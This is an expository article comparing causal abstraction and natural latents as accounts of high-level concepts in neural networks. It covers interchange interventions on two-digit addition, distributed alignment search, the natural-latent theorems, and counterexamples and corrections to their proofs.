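# The empirical evidence for causal abstraction and for natural latents

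## What causal abstraction and natural latents each claim about a neural network

Causal abstraction and natural latents are two mathematical accounts of what it means for a system, such as a neural network, to contain a high-level concept. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units arranged in layers. The strengths of the connections between units are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. Anyone who has the network's file can read every number it computes while it runs, but it is seldom clear from these numbers, called activations, how the network gets its answers. A language model that adds two-digit numbers correctly might carry ones into tens as schoolchildren do, look up memorised sums, or use a method no person would have thought of. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out which method a network uses.

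Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and colleagues developed causal abstraction into a tool for studying neural networks. Researchers test it by changing activations inside real language models and recording the outputs, and there are now public benchmarks for these tests. John Wentworth and David Lorell developed natural latents, starting from a question about translation between minds. Their account rests mainly on theorems, and few experiments have tested it directly. Both accounts are about concepts, but their definitions show why evidence for one is usually not evidence for the other.

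### Causal models and interventions

A neural network's weights and activations account for every output, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that this account doesn't help people understand the network. For many tasks, a person can write a short algorithm that uses concepts people understand. Geiger and colleagues ask when such an algorithm is a faithful interpretation of the network and when it is only a plausible one. They build on an older theory of how one causal description can simplify another, developed by Rubenstein and colleagues and by Beckers and Halpern. Researchers have also applied that theory to weather patterns and human brains.

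A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant and leaves the other rules unchanged, so we can work out what the model would have produced if that variable had taken a different value.

A high-level model is a short, readable causal model proposed as an explanation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives one for two-digit addition. Its inputs are the ones digit and the tens digit of each number. A carry variable is 1 if the ones digits add up to ten or more, and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer is the last digit of the sum of the ones digits, and the rest of the answer is the sum of the tens digits and the carry.

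The network is also a causal model, and here it is the low-level model. Its variables are its activations, and its rules come from its weights. It has far more variables than the high-level model, and none of them is labeled.

Causal abstraction holds between a high-level model and a low-level model when interventions on one and the matching interventions on the other have matching effects. Requiring only that the models agree on ordinary inputs would be much too weak. For example, a table listing every sum of two numbers below 100 gives the same answers as the schoolbook method, but it contains no carry, so no change to the table matches the intervention of skipping the carry in the schoolbook method.

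### Alignment maps

To intervene on a high-level variable inside a network, such as the carry in addition, researchers first need a hypothesis about which part of the activations represents it. An alignment map is the function that specifies this part for each variable.

In its simplest form, the map is an alignment, which Geiger and colleagues define as a division of the low-level variables, here the neurons, into non-overlapping groups, with one group for each high-level variable and one that the high-level model ignores. For each high-level variable, a function turns the state of the neurons in its group into a value of that variable. The function for the carry would take a few activations and return 0 or 1.

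In trained networks, however, each concept tends to be spread over many neurons that also take part in other concepts, so the groups would overlap. Researchers deal with this by changing coordinates first. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes the alignment map as a learned, reversible function that turns the list of activations at some point in the network into another list of the same length. A single entry in the new list may then match a single concept, even where no neuron did. If the function is a rotation, each new entry is a weighted sum of the old activations and corresponds to a direction in the space of activations.

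Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the high-level model to train such a rotation. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead learn to rewrite activations as a sparse combination of many features, and their training doesn't specify which variable to find. Benchmark papers call the trainable part of an alignment map a featurizer, whichever method produces it. Researchers disagree about how flexible the map should be. A rotation can miss a concept that the network stores in a curved or tangled form, but an unrestricted map can make almost any network appear to match almost any algorithm.

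### A worked example: 17 + 25 without the carry

The test is an interchange intervention, in which a researcher runs a model on a base input while fixing some variable to the value it takes on a second, counterfactual input, which Sutter and colleagues call the source. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the base input is 17 + 25 and the counterfactual input is 30 + 47.

In the high-level model, the ones digits of 17 + 25 sum to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. The ones digits of 30 + 47 sum to 7, so the carry is 0. The intervention keeps the digits of 17 + 25 but replaces the carry with the 0 from 30 + 47. The last digit is still 2, but the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the model outputs 32 instead of 42.

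The steps in the network run in parallel:

1. Run the network on 30 + 47 and stop at the place where the hypothesis puts the carry. In the illustration this is the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to, at the position of the second number.
2. Apply the alignment map and note the values of the features that supposedly hold the carry. The illustration has two of them.
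3. Run the network on 17 + 25, stop at the same place, and apply the alignment map again. Overwrite those two features with the noted values and leave the remaining features alone.
4. Undo the alignment map, let the rest of the network run as usual, and read the answer.

If the two features play the role of the carry, the answer after the swap should be 32. An answer of 42 would mean the swap made no difference, so the network does not use those features for the carry. An answer of 77, the result of 30 + 47, would suggest that the features hold the whole result of that sum. An answer of 47 would suggest that they hold the last digit of that result, since the 4 would come from the base input and the 7 from the counterfactual input. The high-level model rules out all three of these answers, so an answer of 32 is some evidence for it.

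Importing a value from another input has an advantage over setting activations to zero or adding noise because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, the features only take values that the network actually produces on some input. A strange output after an interchange intervention is therefore less likely to come from putting the network in a state that no ordinary input produces, though a mixture of two ordinary states can still be unusual.

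A single match is weak evidence, so researchers test many input pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of addition in the Llama language model, calls an algorithm a causal abstraction of the network on a set of input pairs if the two outputs agree for every pair. An IIA of 100% therefore shows causal abstraction only on the pairs tested.

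The choice of pairs also determines how well features with no influence on the network would score. Suppose the counterfactual input were 38 + 14. Its ones digits add up to 12, so its carry is 1, and the high-level model predicts that the answer will stay at 42. Mueller and colleagues note that swapping the carry changes the answer for about half of random pairs. Features with no influence would therefore still score about 50% on random pairs, because the network would keep giving its ordinary answer, which would often match the prediction. To address this, they add pairs chosen so that the answer has to change. They also discard pairs on which the network gets one of the original sums wrong, since a model of correct addition doesn't apply to them.

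A correct alignment would give the 32 in the illustration. Mueller and colleagues looked for the carry in two real language models and found weak evidence for it at best.

### Observables, latents and a biased die

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from a different problem, one that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Two people, or a person and an AI system, can make the same predictions about the world while thinking about it in quite different terms. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same environment and end up with the same predictions. They ask under what conditions Alice can be sure that one of her concepts can be translated into Bob's terms, whatever those turn out to be.

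They make this precise with two kinds of variable. The observables are the chosen parts of the data, such as two halves of a text or two distant regions of a gas. A latent variable is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain how the observables are related. Alice's and Bob's concepts are the latent variables in their respective models. "Translatable" means that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, so the value of hers can be worked out from the value of his.

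A die of unknown bias illustrates the conditions a latent must meet. The first 500 of 1,000 rolls are one observable, X₁, and the last 500 are another, X₂. The latent, Λ, is the die's bias, meaning the probabilities of its six faces.

The two halves are plainly related. Suppose the die lands on six 30% of the time. Someone who counts about 150 sixes in the first half will expect about 150 in the second, where a fair die would give about 83. Now tell that person the bias. The first half has become useless for predicting the second, because each roll depends on the bias and on nothing else. This is mediation: the observables are independent of one another once the latent is known. In symbols,

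P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

The other condition is redundancy, which means that one can recover the latent from each observable alone. Either half of the rolls is enough to estimate the bias. With 500 rolls the typical error in the frequency of sixes is about two percentage points, so the halves give nearly the same estimate. Exact redundancy would require functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) every time.

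A natural latent is a latent that satisfies both conditions. The bias of the die does so only approximately, because one can estimate the probability of a six from five hundred rolls only to about one decimal place. One can round the bias until either half reliably gives the same rounded value, but mediation then holds slightly less well, because the halves still depend on each other through the digits that rounding removed. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let each condition fail by a stated number of bits (one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss) and prove versions of their theorems that allow for these errors.

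Both conditions are needed. The complete record of the first 500 rolls mediates perfectly, because anyone who has it can learn nothing more about X₂ from X₁, but nobody could reconstruct that record from the second half. A constant, such as the number 7, can be recovered from either half but accounts for none of the dependence between them. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an essay for readers without the mathematics, describes a natural latent as "all and only" the information that the parts share. It also gives an example in which both conditions hold exactly. Alice draws green and purple lines, copies only the green ones onto a second sheet, and passes that sheet to Bob, who adds his own purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent between the finished pictures.

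Natural latents do not always exist, and whether they do can depend on how the data is divided. The essay's example is three flips of a biased coin, with each flip as a separate observable. A variable recoverable from the first flip alone either carries no information or gives the result of that flip. A variable with no information fails because it leaves the flips related through the unknown bias, and the result of the first flip fails because it can't be recovered from the second. So there is no natural latent, even though the coin, like the die, has a bias. But if 1,000 flips are divided into two batches of 500, the bias is a natural latent.

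The same approach connects the mathematics to everyday concepts. A single dog may be atypical, for example by having three legs, so it can't show what dogs are generally like. Two large random samples of dogs would each show this approximately, so the general properties of dogs are a candidate for a natural latent between the samples. On this view, people can learn a word like "dog" because they can arrive at the same summary of dogs even if they have met different ones.

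In this setting, if Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of his exactly when hers is a natural latent.

### Where the two accounts differ

Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about one particular network. The researcher has to supply the high-level model or the alignment hypothesis, and *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) contrasts causal abstraction with its own proposed method on this point. If the network adds by a method nobody has thought of, the test can reject the hypothesis that it carries digits, but won't identify the method it uses.

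Natural latents are defined for a probability distribution over observables that has been divided into parts. Given the distribution and the parts, whether a natural latent exists is a mathematical fact, and no one needs to guess at an algorithm beforehand. Someone still has to choose the parts, and Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that Alice and Bob agree on them. The definition doesn't involve a neural network, so the bias of the die is a natural latent between the two halves of the rolls whether or not anyone has trained a network to predict them.

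The carry is a good variable in a high-level model of addition, but it is not a natural latent between the two numbers being added if those numbers are random and independent. Redundancy fails because the carry can't be recovered from 17 alone, since it is 1 if the other number is 25 and 0 if the other number is 30. Mediation fails because the two numbers become dependent once the carry is known. For example, if the carry is 1 and one number ends in 1, the other must end in 9. A network could therefore carry exactly as schoolchildren do and earn an IIA of 100%, and that result would not support natural latents over these observables.

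Conversely, a network trained on dice rolls might encode a die's bias, the natural latent, in its activations without using it to predict the next roll. One could read the bias from the activations, but swapping its value would not change the prediction, so a causal abstraction with the bias as its variable would fail.

The two claims therefore require different kinds of evidence. Causal abstraction is tested by changing a network's internals and observing what the network does. The evidence for natural latents consists of statistical facts about data (independence, recoverability) and facts about whether separate agents can translate each other's variables. The definition of a natural latent doesn't mention interventions on a network.

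### Three separate things to test

We can ask three questions about both causal abstraction and natural latents. We can ask whether the mathematics is sound, whether the methods built on it are useful, and whether the empirical claim is true that trained networks contain variables of the kind the account describes.

Proofs establish the mathematical claims, regardless of what trained networks contain. For example, Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment between variables and groups of neurons breaks down into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others into one, and merging values that make no difference. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem is also proved, but with real data almost everything depends on its approximate version, and so on how large the errors can get before the guarantee becomes useless.

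A method is useful if it finds a variable that is present, and does so better than a simpler method. Researchers can test this by building a network by hand around a known algorithm and checking whether the method recovers it, or by comparing several methods' scores on the same task. DAS beats sparse autoencoders at locating a variable, but this does not establish that the network computes with that variable. A comparable result for natural latents would be a procedure that takes data, or a network's activations, and returns a latent that demonstrably satisfies both conditions and helps one system interpret another. The essay's own check is more modest. The reader judges whether the parts are independent given the candidate latent, and whether any one part would be enough to estimate it.

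Under causal abstraction, each claim that a given network implements a given algorithm is a separate empirical hypothesis, and the framework itself does not predict that any of them is true. Geiger and colleagues regard this as a strength, since researchers can measure and change everything inside a network and so test each hypothesis more rigorously than they could in a brain or an economy. The results can still be ambiguous, whether scores are low or high. Mueller and colleagues could not tell from low scores for the carry whether the networks have no carry or store it in a form that their alignment maps could not express. Sutter and colleagues argue that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful interpretation but not sufficient, because an alignment map can link parts of a network that have no connection in its normal operation.

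The empirical claim associated with natural latents is the natural abstraction hypothesis that many different learning systems in the same environment come to use roughly the same high-level concepts. Wentworth's wider research programme developed around this hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of that programme, separates the hypothesis from any particular mathematical description of the shared concepts. This distinction affects how to interpret the evidence, because networks might converge on concepts that aren't natural latents, or might not represent natural latents that exist in the data.

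Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect neural networks to learn natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary of one part of the world that keeps everything relevant to another part, so computing it would help a system with limited capacity predict one from the other. It is also the most that one can learn reliably from any single part, which should favour it in systems that have to cope with missing or unreliable inputs. They present these reasons as intuitions and say that convergence was not the main focus of their paper. No theorem in the paper shows that training will produce a network that contains natural latents. Finding similar internal representations in two networks would give some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but showing that what they share is a natural latent would require specifying the observables and measuring mediation and redundancy over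 them.

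## The theorems behind natural latents and the errors found in them

The case for natural latents rests on two theorems, both with short proofs. The first is about any two latents over the same observables, one satisfying mediation and the other redundancy. The second applies the first to Alice and Bob. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to add several stronger claims, but they disproved one themselves, and two readers found a fatal error in the proof of another.

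### A mediator determines every redundant latent

Suppose a latent Λ mediates between two observables, X₁ and X₂, and a second latent, Λ′, satisfies redundancy, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Wentworth and Lorell prove that Λ′ must then be a function of Λ.

In the exact case, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent once the value of Λ is fixed, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ, which makes it a function of Λ.

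If small patches of a photograph of a red bicycle are each enough to tell the bicycle's colour, the patches share that information. Intuitively, a mediator has to account for everything the patches share, so it has to include the colour.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. By the theorem, every mediator determines it, and it determines every redundant latent. So if two people each have a natural latent over the same observables, each latent determines the other, and the two differ only in how their values are labelled.

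The approximate version needs a measure of error for each condition. The mediation error, ε_med, is the number of bits that X₁ still gives about X₂ once we know Λ. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing one observable, taking whichever observable is worse. For two observables the theorem becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where the left side is the uncertainty about Λ′, in bits, that remains once we know Λ. If both errors are zero, no uncertainty remains and we are back at the exact theorem.

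The proven bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, so Wentworth and Lorell treat 1,000 die rolls as two observables of 500 rolls each rather than as 1,000 separate ones. The die's bias is approximately natural either way.

### What Alice can guarantee about Bob's concepts

The translatability theorem has three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observables X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else.
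- They agree on how to split the data into X₁ and X₂.
- Alice's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ in her model, and Bob's does so in his.

Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" half follows from the first theorem, since Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator. For the "only if" half, Bob could use the full record of X₁ as his latent, such as the record of the first 500 rolls of the die, which mediates perfectly. He could also use the full record of X₂. Alice's guarantee has to hold in both cases, so her latent must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which makes it redundant.

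This second half is a worst-case result. It shows that no weaker condition guarantees that Alice's latent will translate for every possible Bob, including one who explains the world by memorising half of it. If Alice knew something about how Bob forms concepts, other latents of hers might also translate, so Wentworth and Lorell call their conditions the most general "absent further constraints".

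The third assumption is demanding because it requires Bob's latent to explain all of the dependence between the two observables. Wentworth and Lorell defend this as a normal aim when building a generative model. The exact theorem does not cover a person or a network that has noticed only some of the ways two things are related, and the approximate version's guarantee weakens as more dependence is left unexplained.

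### Two batches of 1,000 coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through one numerical example. Carol has a coin and thinks its bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and writes down the median result, which is heads if more than half of the flips came up heads. Then she flips it another 1,000 times and does the same.

The two batches are the observables, and the bias is the mediator. The flips are independent once we know the bias, so it mediates exactly and ε_med = 0. The redundant latent is the median of the first batch. Carol can compute it exactly from the first batch but can only guess it from the second. Her guess will nearly always be right unless the bias is close to one half.

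Averaged over all possible results, the uncertainty in that guess comes to 0.058 bits. A rough check gives the same figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the median is in real doubt for about 6% of possible biases, and where it is in doubt it is worth about one bit. The theorem then gives

H(median | bias) ≤ 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

This bound is useful because the median carries at most about one bit, but it is loose. The formula counts the redundancy error twice, although the error for the first batch is zero. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the reader to show that a bound of 0.058 bits also holds. The true value is even lower, roughly 0.04 bits, because once we know the bias, only one batch's random scatter matters instead of two.

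The example illustrates the first theorem but has no good natural latent. The median is nearly redundant but a poor mediator, because the two batches share almost four bits of information and the median accounts for less than one of them. The exact bias is a perfect mediator, but one batch reveals it only roughly, as with the die. A good natural latent would have to fall between the median and the exact bias, such as a rounded bias, but the paper does not calculate the errors for one.

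### Tiny mixtures

The approximate theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about the observables. No two people or separately trained neural networks do. A more useful theorem would show that if two agents' predictions are close, their natural latents contain nearly the same information.

In June 2024, more than a year before the paper, Wentworth and Lorell showed that this is false when closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the most convenient measure for their theory. The KL divergence is the average number of bits of evidence that data drawn from one distribution provide for that distribution over another. Their counterexample, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, is a channel that carries a million random bits, with input X₁ and output X₂.

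If the channel works, the output equals the input, and the natural latent is the whole message. If the channel is broken, the output is random and independent of the input, so the empty latent, which carries no information, is natural. Alice assigns a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is very little for two million bits of data. The message is a natural latent for Alice with an error of about a billionth of a bit, and the empty latent is a natural latent for Bob with an equally small error, even though the message carries a million bits and the empty latent carries none. Longer messages and smaller probabilities can make the errors arbitrarily small, while the gap between the latents grows exponentially with the divergence.

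Several readers doubted that this was a defect. Alice and Bob hold opposite views about the channel, and changing either one's mind would take evidence with odds of about a quadrillion to one, so perhaps they should have different concepts. One reader compared them with neuroscientists who reorganise their whole picture of the brain after reading a short paper about a decisive experiment. On this view, the counterexample shows only that KL divergence is a poor measure of whether two minds see the world alike.

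That seems right about the example, but it doesn't supply the missing theorem. Divergence also adds up quickly in ordinary cases. Two language models whose predictions differ by an average of a hundredth of a bit per token (a word or part of a word) are 50 bits apart after 5,000 tokens. Such models may well share their concepts, but the existing theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Wentworth and Lorell considered three solutions. The first is to replace KL divergence with another measure of closeness, which they were reluctant to do because they hoped to connect the theory to thermodynamics, where KL divergence fits well. The second is to define natural latents over a single true distribution that both agents are trying to learn. The third is to require a more robust kind of latent, which they build by resampling, or drawing each observable afresh from its distribution given the others. In the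 channel example, the two resampled latents still differ in content by about a million bits, but what their values imply about the data differs by only about 100 bits on average.

A month later they added a general bound for latents of this kind. The bound grows with the number of observables, and they called it mediocre. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) shows that a latent that remains natural when the proportions of a mixture change is also natural over each distribution in the mixture. The message in the channel example isn't such a latent, because it stops being natural once the broken channel becomes likely.

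### Stochastic and deterministic redundancy

Redundancy has had two definitions. The September 2025 paper uses a deterministic one, under which each observable alone must leave almost no uncertainty about the latent. In a draft dated March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker, stochastic definition, under which removing any one observable must not lose any information about the latent. With two observables, X₁ alone, X₂ alone and the pair must all give the same probabilities for the latent's value, however spread out those probabilities are.

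An unrelated coin toss shows how the stochastic and deterministic definitions differ. If its outcome is added to a natural latent, the combined variable is still a natural latent under the stochastic definition, because neither observable gives any information about the toss. It fails the deterministic definition because the toss cannot be recovered from either observable.

The weaker definition gave weaker theorems. Bob's latent now determined only the probability distribution of Alice's latent, not its value. The theorems also needed the assumption that Alice's and Bob's latents are connected only through the observables. Without it, the random part of Alice's latent could be related to the observables in ways that Bob's latent doesn't capture. Alice can make the assumption true by replacing her latent with a fresh random draw from its distribution given the observables, but then the guarantee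 covers the replacement and not her original latent.

Wentworth and Lorell explain the change in the post that introduced the September paper. They call the earlier version mediocre and complain of an "ugly and confusing caveat" running through it, presumably the additional assumption. They had known that deterministic latents would give a cleaner account, which *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* had already set out in July 2024. They kept the stochastic definition because they worried that the deterministic one would exclude too many real cases.

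Wentworth and Lorell changed their minds because they thought they had proved that if a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable errors exists too. The exact case is easy to prove by replacing the latent with the list of its values' probabilities given X₁. By redundancy, the list is the same given X₂, so it can be worked out from either observable. The approximate case was much harder. In April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof. They worked on the problem themselves for most of the next four months, and closed the bounty in August when they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

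### The flaw in the resampling proof

One step in that proof was a theorem from a separate post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The theorem concerns a latent Λ that is approximately redundant in the stochastic sense, and a new latent Λ′ drawn at random from the distribution of Λ given X₂. Because the draw uses only X₂, X₁ adds no information about Λ′ once X₂ is known. The post claimed that X₂ likewise adds little information about Λ′ once X₁ is known, with an error at most nine times the larger of the two original errors for Λ.

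The proof ran as follows:

1. Replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with some small probability and is otherwise an uninformative constant. This shrinks every error by the same factor, so it is enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors.
2. When two distributions are very close, the KL divergence between them is almost proportional to the square of an ordinary geometric distance. Use that distance instead.
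3. Bound the distance for the new latent with the triangle inequality, going by way of distances already known to be small.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy had planned to try for the bounty themselves. When the proof appeared, they decided to study it and try to tighten the factor of nine, as part of a project with the research group Dovetail. They recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found the flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days confirming it.

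The flaw is that the rescaling in step 1 doesn't make the approximation in step 2 any more accurate. The approximation needs the *ratio* of the two distributions' probabilities to be close to one, but the rescaling shrinks both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If one distribution gives an outcome a probability of 0.2 and the other gives it 0.1, dividing both by a million makes the difference tiny, but one is still twice the other.

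Both the proof and the theorem were wrong. Harwood and Jeremy found a distribution in which the new error was more than ten times the larger of the two original errors. They then found a family of distributions in which the ratio grows without limit, so no larger constant can replace the nine. Wentworth and Lorell had found similar cases in their own numerical search but attributed them to rounding errors. The cases remained when Harwood and Jeremy used exact symbolic arithmetic.

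Wentworth and Lorell posted updates as they checked the counterexample. At one point they put the chance above 80% that it was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". Their first idea for a repair was to count only errors in the predictions about the observables, instead of errors in the joint distribution of latent and observables. They reasoned that mistakes about a private mental variable matter only if they lead to mistakes about the world.

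Readers soon noticed that the redundancy error is always zero under the new measure, because forcing the latent to depend on one observable alone doesn't change the probabilities of the observables. Every latent would therefore count as redundant. Another objection, about mediation, was that a latent could predict well on average and still be badly wrong once someone learned its value, and learning the value is the point of having a latent. Wentworth and Lorell agreed that the measure could not work for redundancy in that form.

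They did obtain a weaker result, with some help from a language model. Suppose we resample the latent so that it depends only on X₁, and then resample it again so that it depends only on X₂. The KL divergence between the original and final distributions is at most the sum of the two original redundancy errors. This bound doesn't show that the resampled latent is redundant, which was the claim that failed.

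None of this affects the two theorems in the September 2025 paper, since their proofs don't use resampling, but it does affect how widely they apply. If some data had a good stochastic natural latent but no good deterministic one, the theorems wouldn't apply to it. The post introducing the paper now has a correction saying that the supporting proof had a fatal flaw and the problem was open again.

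Some evidence still suggested that the bounty claim was true. One participant in the discussion spent most of a week looking for counterexamples, partly by hand, and found no case where the best deterministic latent had more than twice the error of the best stochastic one. In July 2026, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* reported that the claim holds for Gaussian data (data that follow a joint bell curve) and that the remaining difficulty lies in distributions like the tiny mixtures.

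*Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, published about a year after the first proof, gives a new proof of the general claim. It bounds the sum of the errors rather than each error separately, and a reader's comment explains why this is probably unavoidable. A stochastic latent can depend on an independent coin toss, so that it is informative on one outcome and blank on the other. If the informative outcome is rare, the latent mediates very slightly better than a constant would and has almost no redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't mix the two options, so it has to be informative all the time to match that slight improvement, which makes its redundancy error much larger. This problem disappears if the mediation error is allowed to rise a little, because a constant latent is then enough.

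The first proof convinced its authors, but two people spent 20 hours on it and found that it was wrong. The second proof needs similar scrutiny before anyone builds on it.

### How small the errors can be

Even if the bounty claim is now settled, it means only that deterministic latents do about as well as stochastic ones, and leaves open how well either can do. Two posts from 2026 answer that question for simple cases by connecting natural latents to work in information theory from the 1970s.

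*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* compares three quantities. The first, due to Gács and Körner, is the most information that two people can each extract from their own observable while being certain to agree. The second is the mutual information, the number of bits one observable gives about the other. The third, due to Wyner, is the least information that a perfect mediator can carry. The first is never larger than the second, and the second is never larger than the third. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

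The three quantities are rarely equal. If X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is an exact copy of it, all three are one bit, and the toss is an exact natural latent. If the copy is replaced with an unrelated toss 1% of the time, the mutual information falls only from 1 to 0.955 bits, but the information that both people can extract with certainty drops to zero, because every combination of results has become possible. With a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, the extractable information is 0, the mutual information is 0.531 bits, and the third quantity is 0.873 bits. Real measurements nearly always contain some noise, so exact natural latents should be very rare outside constructed examples.

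The errors of approximate latents obey an identity that holds for any two observables and any latent. Using the stochastic measure of redundancy,

total redundancy error = (information in the latent − information the observables share) + mediation error.

For the copy that is wrong 10% of the time, any perfect mediator carries at least 0.873 bits, but the observables share only 0.531 bits. Its two redundancy errors must therefore add up to at least 0.342 bits.

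For Gaussian data, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* works out the full trade-off between mediation error and redundancy error. If mediation is perfect, the redundancy error for each observable rises towards half a bit as the observables become more alike, and falls to zero only if they are identical. The smallest achievable value for the larger of the two errors approaches about a fifth of a bit. The deterministic measure of redundancy is never smaller than the stochastic one, so the September 2025 definition can't get below these limits either.

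The half bit also appears in the die example. If Alice and Bob each roll the same die many times, adding Bob's rolls to Alice's doubles her data. This halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, which gives her half a bit more information about it. The gain is the same however many times they each roll, so the exact bias never becomes fully redundant.

The error matters more when the parts of the data share less information. Two Gaussian measurements with a correlation of 0.99 share about 2.8 bits, so an error of a fifth of a bit is tolerable. At a correlation of 0.5, they share only about a fifth of a bit, and the smallest achievable error is a little under a tenth of a bit, or about 40% of what they share. Natural latents should therefore be useful mainly where the parts of the data share a lot of information, as two large samples of the same thing do.

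### From the theorems to a trained network

The theorems' conclusions follow if their conditions hold, but researchers would have to measure whether those conditions hold for two halves of a text or two regions of a photograph. If a latent carries one bit, a bound of 0.12 bits means that Bob's latent nearly determines it, while a bound of one bit is uninformative.

Even when the guarantee is perfect, "Alice's latent is a function of Bob's" means only that such a function exists. The function may be very complicated, and the theorem gives no method for finding it. Wentworth and Lorell say that the agents would still have to do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which latents.

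The mediator used to prove the "only if" half of the theorem is also a difficult case for neural networks. If Bob is a network whose latent is only a stored copy of the first 500 rolls, that copy mediates perfectly and an approximate value of the die's bias is a function of it, so the theorem's conclusion holds. But the network has not computed the bias, and no part of it represents the bias separately from the rolls. Causal abstraction has a similar problem when the alignment map is unrestricted. Showing that a network has the bias as a separate concept would require finding a variable in its activations that carries the bias but not the details of the individual rolls.

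## Causal abstraction in networks with known mechanisms and in single case studies

To test whether a network contains a variable, such as a carry or the bias of a die, researchers first have to find where it might be represented, and they can't see this from the activations alone. Until 2023 they tried one group of neurons after another and kept the group with the highest IIA. This was slow, and it could only find variables that were each stored in a separate group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to remove both limits. DAS replaces most of the trial and error with training.

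### How distributed alignment search works

Geiger and colleagues built a network with two hidden units by hand to explain why a rotation is needed. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. The high-level model has one variable for each input and combines them at the end. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers, and outputs "true" if the sum is above 1.8.

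With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the counterfactual input, swapping the first variable makes both variables true in the high-level model, so its output becomes "true". The obvious counterpart in the network is to swap the first hidden unit. This raises the sum from 0.60 to 1.54, which is still below 1.8, so the network still outputs "false" and the test fails. But if we first rotate the two hidden values back by 20 degrees, each coordinate is exactly one of the inputs. Swapping the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives a sum of 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The network therefore does contain both variables, but each is spread over the same two units.

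Here anyone can read the right rotation off the weights. In a trained network nobody can, so DAS learns it:

1. Choose a high-level model and one of its variables.
2. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, *k*, for the variable to occupy.
3. Draw pairs of base and counterfactual inputs. For each pair, use the high-level model to work out the correct output after the variable is swapped.
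4. Perform the interchange intervention on each pair, swapping the first *k* entries of the rotated activations.
5. Compare the output with the high-level model's answer, and adjust the rotation slightly so that this answer becomes more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 over many pairs, then measure the IIA with the final rotation.

If h_b and h_c are the activations on the base and counterfactual inputs, R is the rotation, and D keeps the first *k* entries of a list and sets the rest to zero, the swap in step 4 is

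h_new = R⁻¹ [ (I − D) R h_b + D R h_c ].

Researchers repeat the procedure for other layers, positions and values of *k*. To save computation, Mueller and colleagues train only the *k* directions they swap rather than the full rotation.

The high-level model supplies the training labels, so DAS searches for the subspace that makes the hypothesis look most accurate. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that users of the method take a successful search as sufficient evidence for the hypothesis. Later control experiments cast doubt on that assumption. A high score therefore means little until we know how well a wrong hypothesis would score under the same search.

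### Equality and entailment

The first real test used a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. So A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are true, while A, B, C, C is false. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network until it made no mistakes, even on objects it had not seen in training.

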